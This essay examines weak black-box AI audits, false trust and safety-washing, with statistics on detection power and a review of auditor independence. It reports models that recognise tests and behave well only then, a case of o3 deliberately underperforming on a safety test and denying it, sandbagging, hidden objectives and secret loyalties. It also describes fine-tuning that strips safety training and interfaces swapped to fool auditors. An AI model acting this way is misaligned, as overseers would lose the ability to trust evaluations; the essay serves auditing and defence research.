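# Weak black-box audits of AI systems: false trust and safety-washing

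## The argument that a weak audit can do harm

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. It is meant to inform people other than the developer. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a list of dangers the auditor looks for. New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. Some developers of the most capable AI models have also voluntarily let outside organisations test their models.

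Some critics argue that a weak audit can leave the public worse off than no audit, even though audits are meant to uncover faults and help outsiders judge how far to trust a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make this argument in two sentences of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

### Who conducts an audit

AI audits descend from field studies of discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a study in which two testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers record over many encounters whether landlords treat the two differently. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way, using real or simulated users as the testers. The word "audit" has since taken on many other meanings. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman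 and Julia Trehu found no settled understanding of the term, so a law that mentions an audit may be referring to a company's assessment of itself or to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, sort auditors by their tie to the developer:

- Internal (or first-party) auditors work for the organisation that built the system. The EU's AI Act leaves the assessment of many high-risk systems to their own providers.
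- Contracted (second-party) auditors sell the developer an audit as a service. Facebook commissioned one in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer, who delivered an 89-page report on the company's civil rights record two years later.
- Fully independent (third-party) auditors have no contract with the developer. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, draws the line in the same place and counts journalists and independent researchers among them.

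People often use "third party" more loosely, to mean any outside firm, even one the developer pays. Outsiders learn from an internal audit only if the company publishes it, and Goodman and Trehu warn that the company can then make claims that nobody outside can verify.

### What the auditor gets to see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The used-car analogy in the last column holds up fairly well.

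| Access | What the auditor gets | The equivalent for a used car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else | A test drive |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words | A test drive with a diagnostic reader plugged in |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values inside it as it works) and its gradients (how its output responds to small changes), plus the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further | A mechanic takes the engine apart, alters it and runs it again |
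| Outside-the-box | Information about development and use: training data, code, documentation, internal test results | The service history and the factory's records |

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale on which each level includes the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale, because an auditor may hold a model's weights and know nothing about the data used to train it. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights.

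Researchers use these labels differently. Hartmann and colleagues, who adapt a seven-step scale by Koshiyama and colleagues, use "grey-box" for access to outcome data, which differs from access to next-word probabilities. A reader who sees one of these labels in an audit report does better to look for the list of what the auditor had access to.

### The passage and its three claims

Casper and colleagues write in their discussion section that poor audits, such as black-box audits, "can increase public or regulatory trust in systems on false grounds" and so prevent appropriate outside scrutiny. They add that such audits enable safety-washing or ethics-washing by developers whose systems contribute to risks and who invest too little in methods to address them. Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing.

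That is the whole passage, and it contains three claims of rather different kinds.

The claim that audits raise trust on false grounds is that people who read that a system passed become more confident in it than the tests warrant. Researchers could check this by showing people audit reports and then asking what they think of the system.

The claim that audits prevent due scrutiny concerns what regulators, journalists and researchers do after an audit. As the claim is worded, the loss of scrutiny follows from the misplaced trust, because people who feel reassured stop looking. Checking this would require a record of inspections or investigations that somebody dropped, or never began, because an audit existed.

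The claim that audits enable safety-washing is about the developer, who can cite an audit instead of doing safety work. A developer can try this whether or not anyone is persuaded, and the evidence would come from comparing what the company says with what it does.

Casper and colleagues say that these effects can occur and cite other works, but they don't measure the effects themselves. On trust and scrutiny, they cite two papers on accounting scandals, one about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a fraud, and one about Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. On safety-washing, they cite an economics article on cheap talk (statements the speaker loses nothing by making), a legal paper on cosmetic compliance and a philosophical paper on virtue signalling. These are reasonable places to look for precedents. In well-known finance cases, investors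 relied on an auditor's signature and lost their money, so the mechanism does exist in finance. The citations don't show how often it operates among readers of AI audits.

In an appendix to the same paper, Casper and colleagues also list greater trust among the benefits of good audits. They argue that passing an audit raises trust in developers and their systems, which lets the public calibrate its trust better. Raising trust where the evidence allows is part of an audit's purpose, so they object to a gain in trust only when it goes beyond what the audit's evidence supports. That excess can be called false trust.

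### Earlier writing on audit-washing

The idea predates the paper. It follows the pattern of green-washing (winning environmental credit through cosmetic steps) and of ethics-washing, which does the same with statements of ethical principle. Sloane's 2021 op-ed, *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, called bias audits promising but found the current approaches seriously inadequate. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that policy on algorithmic accountability had neglected lessons from other fields, above all the need for third parties to participate effectively.

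Audit-washing is the use of an inadequate audit to lend credibility to a system or practice. In the German Marshall Fund version of *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) describe a poor audit as meaningless at best, and at worst as an excuse for the harms it was supposed to reduce. One of their cases is HireVue, which sells AI hiring software. HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, but critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

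Another of their examples comes from privacy regulation. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that success in these assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period assessed, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. This is closer to evidence than anything in the passage by Casper and colleagues, though it concerns the quality of the assessments and not their effect on trust.

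Goodman and Trehu also describe a harm that the later paper leaves out. Auditors of a hiring algorithm may check whether it treats groups equally but assume that it measures something real about job applicants. If the theory behind the tool is pseudo-science, a favourable audit makes it look legitimate when perhaps nobody should use it.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for developers, also conceded in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that audits might do net harm through false confidence. Three of the people who worked on that paper later co-wrote the one by Casper and colleagues. Auditors or readers may misjudge how much assurance a test gives, or a developer may deliberately use an audit to make its safety look better than it is. Apollo also feared that developers would neglect their own safety work because they expected auditors to catch any problems. It still concluded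 that auditing would be strongly positive with careful communication, better methods and perhaps licensing of auditors. Because an auditing organisation has an interest in reaching that conclusion, its concession that audits might do harm carries more weight than its optimism.

People still raise this concern. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk about what people mean when they call for audits, warns against checkbox exercises that provide false confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a programme for auditing the leading AI companies and also warn that auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise.

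### How much false trust a pass can create

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can make the claim about trust precise. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a buyer thinks, before any audit, that a system is 70% likely to be safe. Safe systems pass the audit 95% of the time, and the remaining 5% fail through false alarms. Write *d* for the audit's detection power, the probability that it finds a serious fault if there is one. An unsafe system then passes with probability 1 − *d*, and after a pass the buyer should believe:

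P(safe | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × (1 − *d*))

In a group of 1,000 systems, of which 700 are safe and 300 are not, 665 of the safe ones pass whatever the audit's detection power. If the audit catches 80% of the unsafe systems, the other 60 also pass, so 665 of the 725 passing systems are safe, or about 92%. If it catches only 10%, 270 unsafe systems pass, and the safe share falls to 665 of 935, or about 71%.

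| Detection power | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system which passed is safe | False trust if the buyer assumes 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 | 92% | none |
| 50% | 150 | 82% | 10 points |
| 10% | 270 | 71% | 21 points |
| 5% | 285 | 70% | 22 points |

A buyer who mistakes the 10% audit for the 80% audit therefore has about 21 percentage points of false trust. The buyer expects about 8 in every 100 systems that pass to be unsafe, when the true number is 29. If the buyer purchases only at 90% confidence or above, this mistake leads them to buy a system they would otherwise reject. The audit in the bottom row is worthless because safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, so a pass leaves the buyer's confidence at the 70% they started with.

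The size of the error depends on how safe the reader already thought the system was. Someone who thought it 95% likely to be safe gains only about 4 points of false trust from the same confusion. Someone who began at 30% gains about 36, because a real 80% audit would have raised their estimate to 67% and the weak one supports only 31%. Up to a point, then, the confusion does the most damage among doubters, the people a developer has most reason to persuade.

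A weak audit is not deceptive in itself, and a pass misleads only readers who overestimate how often the audit catches unsafe systems. A buyer who knows that it catches one in ten raises their confidence from 70% to 71% after a pass, and loses nothing except possibly the fee. This is why the first conclusion of Casper and colleagues' paper is that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods the auditor used. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) had already recommended a legal requirement to disclose key components of audit findings so that peers could review them.

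Leaving access and methods out of an audit report hurts good auditors too. A buyer who cannot tell which of the two audits took place, and thinks each equally likely, should be about 80% confident in the system after a pass. That is 9 points too high if the audit was weak and 12 points too low if it was strong. An auditor who did thorough work therefore has good reason to publish the details, and a buyer can fairly ask why another auditor does not.

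But disclosure is a limited remedy. The auditor discloses access and method, and readers must still use these to estimate the audit's detection power. Specialists can do this roughly, but most members of the public cannot, which is one argument for published grades of assurance such as the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Disclosure also does less to address the other two claims. An official whose rules require only that an audit exist may take no further action despite knowing that the audit was thin, and a developer can advertise the pass and leave the details to an appendix.

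### A black-box audit need not be a poor one

The record of independent audits shows that limited access does not by itself make an audit poor, although the passage's opening words, "Poor (e.g., black-box) audits", suggest that it does. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru queried commercial face-analysis services through the interface available to any customer and found gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Hartmann and colleagues note that several products improved afterwards. They also cite Bloomberg's study of bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion and an audit of how YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extreme content. All of these relied on black-box access, as did the studies of landlords from which the practice of auditing developed.

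In each of these cases the auditors looked for a fault, found it and published it. None of them passed a system, so none could create the kind of false trust described in the table. An output that shows a fault proves the fault exists, however much of the model's internals the auditor could see. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence, because a system can receive so many different inputs. The worry about black-box audits is therefore about those that end in reassurance.

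Deep access does not guarantee a good audit either. Casper and colleagues say that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary for rigour but not sufficient. Their last appendix lists other problems, including too little computing power or expertise, too narrow a scope, and auditors with conflicts of interest. An auditor with full access to the weights but only two days to examine them may well have less detection power than a patient outsider with an ordinary account.

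An auditor's level of access affects the chance of detecting a fault, more so for some faults than for others. A police force may be able to find out through queries alone whether face-recognition software is less accurate for some groups of people, provided the test photographs resemble the ones it will use. A ministry would learn far less from the same kind of testing about whether a hidden phrase switches a model into harmful behaviour, so a pass should barely change its estimate of that risk.

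## What the auditor could see and what the tests could have found

An audit's chance of detecting a fault varies widely from fault to fault, so a reader has to name the fault before estimating that chance. The estimate then depends on whether any technique available to the auditor could expose the fault, how many tests the auditor ran, and how closely those tests resembled real use. A reader can rarely get an exact figure, but can often tell an audit with an 80% chance of detecting the fault from one with a 10% chance.

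### Which techniques each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues list 15 evaluation techniques and the kinds of access that allow each one. Black-box access allows four of them, a common form of grey-box access allows five, and full white-box access allows eleven. The remaining four need outside-the-box access. Several of the techniques are "attacks", inputs designed to make a system fail, which auditors use to find out how it behaves at its worst.

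| Least access needed | Technique | What an auditor without it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Fixed test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks found by automated trial and error; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one | Almost everything about the system's behaviour |
| Grey-box | Attacks guided by the probabilities of the model's possible outputs | Bad answers that the model rarely gives but comes close to giving |
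| White-box (de facto or full) | Attacks guided by gradients, alone or combined with other methods | Failures that only very odd inputs set off |
| White-box (de facto or full) | Attacks on the model's internal representations | Hidden triggers and other failures that are hard to reach through inputs |
| White-box (de facto or full) | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Information the model uses but never mentions |
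| White-box (de facto or full) | Fine-tuning | Dangerous abilities that training suppressed without removing |
| Outside-the-box | Review of development methods | Shortcuts that point to likely faults |
| Outside-the-box | Review of training data | Illegal, biased or tampered material |
| Outside-the-box | Tests chosen to complement the developer's own | Gaps in the developer's testing |
| Outside-the-box | Use of source code | Faults in separate parts of the system |

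The fifteenth technique is copying the model's weights, which only full white-box access allows.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who can only sample answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it in 100 tries. An auditor who can also see output probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is from the probability of each successive word, even if it never appears in a sample. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists this gain in accuracy among the reasons for grey-box access.

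An auditor can use gradients to work out which small change to an input would bring the model closer to failing. Many black-box attacks approximate this indirectly, either by estimating the gradient from a large number of queries or by using the gradients of a different model whose weights are public. Casper and colleagues concede that the advantage is smaller for language models, because a word can't be adjusted by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Some black-box methods compete well on these models, and some of the most effective attacks came from people writing prompts by hand. The argument for using gradients on language models is that they help auditors find a different kind of failure, set off by strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

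Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can look for pandering in collected conversations, but finding none proves little about the next conversation. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal representations distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they don't, the model has no basis for that kind of pandering, which is much stronger evidence of its absence.

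Testers can fine-tune a model to look for abilities that it has but does not show. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of this safety training. A black-box auditor who only sees the model refuse learns little about what it could do after such a change. The risk is greatest where the developer publishes the weights, loses them in a leak or lets customers fine-tune the model.

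Outside-the-box access often helps an auditor decide where to look. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Source code and documentation also let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. An auditor who can only query a chatbot cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a harmful request. This matters because the next product built on the same model may lack the filter.

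Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that general-purpose models may behave differently in each product that uses them, so tests of one deployment cannot cover the rest. They compare black-box evaluation to biology without a microscope. The comparison slightly overstates what access to a model's internals offers, since Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods for reading those internals imperfect and say that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

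### What 1,000 clean answers prove

The number of queries limits what a clean result can prove, even where black-box queries could expose a fault. Suppose an auditor sends a system 1,000 queries drawn at random from real use, and the system handles every one correctly. If the system fails on a share *p* of real uses, the chance of 1,000 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after *n* clean tests is close to 3/*n*.

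If people use the system 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.3% means 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the auditor cannot tell which from the test results. To lower the bound to a single failure, the auditor would need to run 300 million queries without a failure, three times the number of uses the audit is meant to cover.

The same reasoning gives the audit's detection power against a fault of known frequency, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

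| How often the fault appears | Failures in 100 million uses | Detection power of 1,000 random queries | Detection power of 100,000 random queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 use in 100 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 use in 1,000 | 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 use in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 use in 10 million | 10 | 0.01% | 1% |

For the fault in the third row, 1,000 random queries are equivalent to the 10% audit in the earlier example, which barely changed the buyer's confidence. For the fault in the last row, a pass is worthless. That fault represents a hidden trigger, a particular input that makes the system misbehave. The trigger would come up by chance only ten times in 100 million uses, but a person who knows it can use it whenever they like.

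These figures assume random queries, and a good auditor can often do better by choosing them. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for measuring whether a system that scores text is less accurate for some social groups than for others. After each batch of queries, the method calculates the largest and smallest accuracy gaps consistent with the answers so far, then queries the cases where those two possibilities differ most. On a hate-speech classifier into which the researchers had built a large bias, it took 144 queries to get within the target error, while ordinary sampling balanced by group took 5,956. On a commercial model that scored biographies, it took 340 queries against 1,748, and the advantage shrank to 148 against 212 with a looser target. Readers of an audit report therefore can't learn much from the number of queries unless they also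 know how the queries were chosen.

The method needs a large pool of cases with known correct answers, and because it measures an average gap, it would not help find a hidden trigger. Directed searches for failures, such as red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), find more faults than random queries do, but their inputs are not a random sample of real use. A search that finds nothing therefore does not support a bound like the rule of three. An auditor who also wants such a bound has to test on a random sample as well.

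### Where more queries do not help

If an auditor runs 1,000 queries and finds no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, but only for inputs like those tested. If a tenth of a chatbot's real conversations are in languages that the auditor left out, and the chatbot fails in 10% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, more than three times that bound. Another million queries in the tested languages, with no failures, would lower the bound without changing the chatbot's actual failure rate.

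*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) finds that New York City's rules on hiring software could let the applicants in an audit differ from the applicants the tool judges. Auditors must test the tool on data from its actual use, and may use invented test cases only when there is too little of that data. But an audit may leave out parts of the record, such as certain periods, if the report discloses this. Applicants whose sex or ethnicity nobody recorded are also left out of the analysis, because the rules forbid auditors to infer it.

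Test results can also differ from real use when the audited company controls the interface that the auditor queries. Under laws such as the Digital Services Act, a platform may build a dedicated interface for auditors and could connect it to a better-behaved system than the one its users get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this substitution if the substitute meets the fairness threshold. The proof assumes that the company knows what the auditor will ask and measure, so it describes a worst case.

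The worked example uses a model that predicts who has a high income and selects women at 24% of the rate at which it selects men. The threshold for compliance is 80%. If the company alters only a few of the answers the auditor receives, the system still fails the fairness test. Once the company alters about 32% of the relevant answers, the auditor concludes that the system complies, and from that point a single-source auditor cannot detect the manipulation, however many queries it makes.

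The remedy in the two-source audit model is to compare the answers from the audit interface with a second source that the company does not control or cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as the service that ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In the simulation, the second source did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checking and had a 70% probability of detecting the 32% manipulation. The auditor also has to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest company. That estimate must come from outside the company being audited, which could otherwise set it high enough to hide its own manipulation.

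During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that TikTok's official data interface and its public one did not agree, which they could see only by comparing the two. The discrepancy alone does not prove intent. An AI model that is not yet on the market has no public version to compare, so the auditor must find another way to confirm that the model under test is the one the company will release. White-box audits have the same problem, since a company could hand over the wrong weights as easily as it could connect the wrong system.

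A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, describe a documented case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), there is growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise adversarial tests and hold back bad behaviour during them, so a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness.

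If a model recognises 900 of an auditor's 1,000 queries as tests and behaves well on all of them, only the other 100 give information about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 3%, and the chance of detecting a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses falls from 63% to 10%. The auditor, who doesn't know which queries the model recognised, would still report 0.3%. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes looking inside the model for signals that distinguish a test from real use. Finding such a signal would show that the model has the information it needs to behave differently under test, though it might never do so.

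Finally, outputs do not show why a system produced them. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its reasoning. A language model's own explanations are not a reliable guide, because they often fail to reflect how it reached its answer. An auditor who does not know the cause of a failure has trouble predicting how the system will treat new kinds of cases, and a developer who trains the system on the failures in the report may fix those without fixing the underlying problem.

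Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's ranking system began, around 2017, to give an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who could read the formula might have questioned the weight at the start, but one limited to queries could at most have noticed that the feed was showing more angry posts.

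### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure detection power directly by planting faults in AI models and counting how many an auditor finds, provided the auditor gets no accidental hints. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models. The researchers checked all 32 models beforehand to make sure that a flawed model answered every query in the same form as its clean version.

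Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams with different access to work out what was wrong. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise involved only one model and four teams, so nobody can separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. It is therefore better evidence that audits can uncover hidden objectives than of what access they need.

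*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, detecting models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to tell which was which. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations), but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, about as many as random guessing would get.

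Besides missing the fault, the auditors raised false alarms. In the first phase they flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. An auditor who flags every model catches every sandbagger but can't distinguish them from honest models, which is why the earlier example fixed the false alarm rate at 5%.

Training was the most effective technique in the exercise, and one correct worked example from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues decline to calculate detection rates from ten models, counting those in a trial round, and one team of auditors. They also note that these sandbaggers were built to fool auditors, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to catch.

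For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

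The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat interface. It did best with three black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and passed all the answers to the agent, with success rates of 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. The white-box tools, which read or altered the audited model's activations, were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on models with the more robust training against confession. One white-box tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to confess to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

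Cywiński and colleagues found much the same with three families of models that kept a secret. One family hid a word, another an encoded instruction, and the third its knowledge of the user's gender. When a small AI auditor asked for the secret directly, the best black-box methods uncovered it more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. White-box methods also helped in those two settings, but less. Nearly every method failed on the hidden word. In an earlier draft, white-box methods had done far better on the hidden word, but most of that advantage came from a flaw in how the researchers had trained the model and disappeared when they corrected it.

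So in the two broadest comparisons, black-box tools beat white-box ones. This counts against the simple claim that deeper access means better detection, and a reader should hesitate to rate an audit higher merely because the auditor looked inside the model. But there are several reasons not to treat the result as a case against deeper access.

An auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool. When extra tools made the agent in *AuditBench* perform worse, it was because the agent ignored some, misread the output of others and got distracted by noisy ones. A more capable agent or a human expert might avoid these mistakes. The white-box tools in these comparisons read or adjusted activations, which covers only part of the list by Casper and colleagues. Neither study tested fine-tuning as a way of auditing, although it worked best against sandbagging, and neither gave the auditor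 the developer's documents or training data.

"Black-box" also covers more here than many readers would expect. Some of the winning tools let the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply, or have the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Both fit the definition, but Cywiński and colleagues note that some of their black-box methods go beyond standard access. The result of an audit through an ordinary customer account may therefore be closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%.

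A real audit may detect less than 58%, because the agent in this test knew that there was a hidden behaviour to find and had ten guesses at it. If a buyer treated 58% as the detection power in the earlier example, a pass would raise their confidence from 70% to 84%. At the 35.5% achieved by ordinary chat, it would rise to 77%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, which would raise confidence to 74%, and no tool beat chat by more than about two points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best resembles future models from leading developers, and they warn that testing on a single kind of model risks false confidence in the tools. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques detected a model's secret loyalty 0% of the time until the auditors knew whom it favoured, and only modestly more often after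 that.

### The case for black-box testing

The computer scientists Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They consider four things a company might open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's basic structure without its learned weights, and the finished model. They argue that only the finished model provides conclusive evidence about the system people will use. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else, depending on choices made during training. An auditor who has read every document but never queried the model therefore doesn't know how it behaves.

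Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the finished model, and Cen and Alur see practical merits in that. It protects trade secrets and private data. It costs comparatively little, so auditors can repeat a test often, and the same test still works if the developer changes the model's design. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, but that it will not be sufficient in every context.

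They overstate one point when they call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the interface connects to the real system and the system does not behave differently under test. Their own closing section lists protection against manipulation as a remaining concern.

To decide how much more access an audit needs, they treat it as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for weighing evidence against a starting assumption. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity *g* that is zero or less when the system complies. For a rule that a system may fail on at most 0.1% of uses, *g* is the failure rate minus 0.1%. If the law presumes compliance, the two hypotheses are:

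H₀: *g* ≤ 0 (the system complies)  
H₁: *g* > 0 (it does not)

The auditor keeps the hypothesis that the system complies (H₀) unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The test's false positive rate is the chance of condemning a compliant system, and its true positive rate is the chance of detecting a noncompliant one. The usual approach is to cap the false positive rate and then look for the test with the highest true positive rate. Neither rate is meaningful until the auditor states assumptions, above all about which inputs the system will receive in use. If the auditor's access does not allow a test with an acceptable true positive rate, the auditor needs more access.

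The starting assumption decides who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance, a system passes unless the auditor proves a fault, so a company does best by disclosing as little as possible. An audit with no queries would pass every system. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption, so withholding information works against it.

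The system that gave the 1,000 clean answers described earlier passes under a presumption of compliance, since no failure turned up. It does not pass under a presumption of non-compliance, because the answers only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and the limit is 0.1%. Meeting that limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean answers. New York's law on hiring software requires a "statistically significant" audit but does not specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that the choice matters, because a test can produce significant evidence only against its starting assumption.

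The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues and accept that deeper access may tell a developer more about how to correct a fault, and that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or establish whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues call the ability to query a system useful. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the examples they have in mind. Cen and Alur often discuss hiring software, where the legal test concerns selection rates, and they see no clear need for anything beyond black-box access once the auditor knows what the real applicants are like. Casper and colleagues worry about rare failures, hidden triggers and suppressed abilities, which an auditor has almost no chance of finding by sampling.

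They differ over how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. They also see the exposure of trade secrets as a real drawback. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny, and would protect secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards. The evidence from planted faults supports Cen and Alur's view that well-designed queries can achieve a lot, at least against faults that show up in the system's answers. But their own burden-of-proof argument suggests that when a company offers only queries and wants a certificate that its model has no hidden objective, the regulator can presume the model has one until the company supplies evidence able to rule it out.

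## Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit the findings

An auditor with good methods and deep access can still produce a lenient audit. The detection rates discussed so far assume that the auditor looks wherever the fault might be and reports everything it finds. A company that picks the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope or approves the report can limit where the auditor looks and what it reports, even if no one falsifies a result.

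### Four ways to soften an audit

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick one known to be lenient. Auditors know that a reputation for leniency can bring in work. Among other remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

Payment gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, especially if the client also buys other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The paper adds two risks that are particularly likely in AI. Assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, which they often cannot sell for some time, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

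The scope of an audit, including the time allowed, determines which faults the auditor can find. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

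An auditor may also need to talk to the company's staff. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

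An audited company might be able to block a report, edit it, or only decide which confidential facts appear in it. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, reported on risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, so METR could state its own conclusions. However, a company could in principle approve only the reassuring evidence.

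| What the company may control | Questions to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | Who picked the auditor, and who can dismiss it? How many others did the company approach? Did any of them start an audit that nobody published? |
| Pay | Who pays, and did they fix the fee before anyone knew the result? Does the fee cover the cost of the tests? What other business do the two do together? Do the auditors own shares in the company, or did they recently work there? |
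| Scope | Who set the questions and the pass mark? Could the auditor follow up an unexpected finding? How much time did the auditor have? Could staff speak freely? |
| Publication | Who can delay, change or stop the report? Could the auditor have published a failure? May the auditor say that something is missing? |

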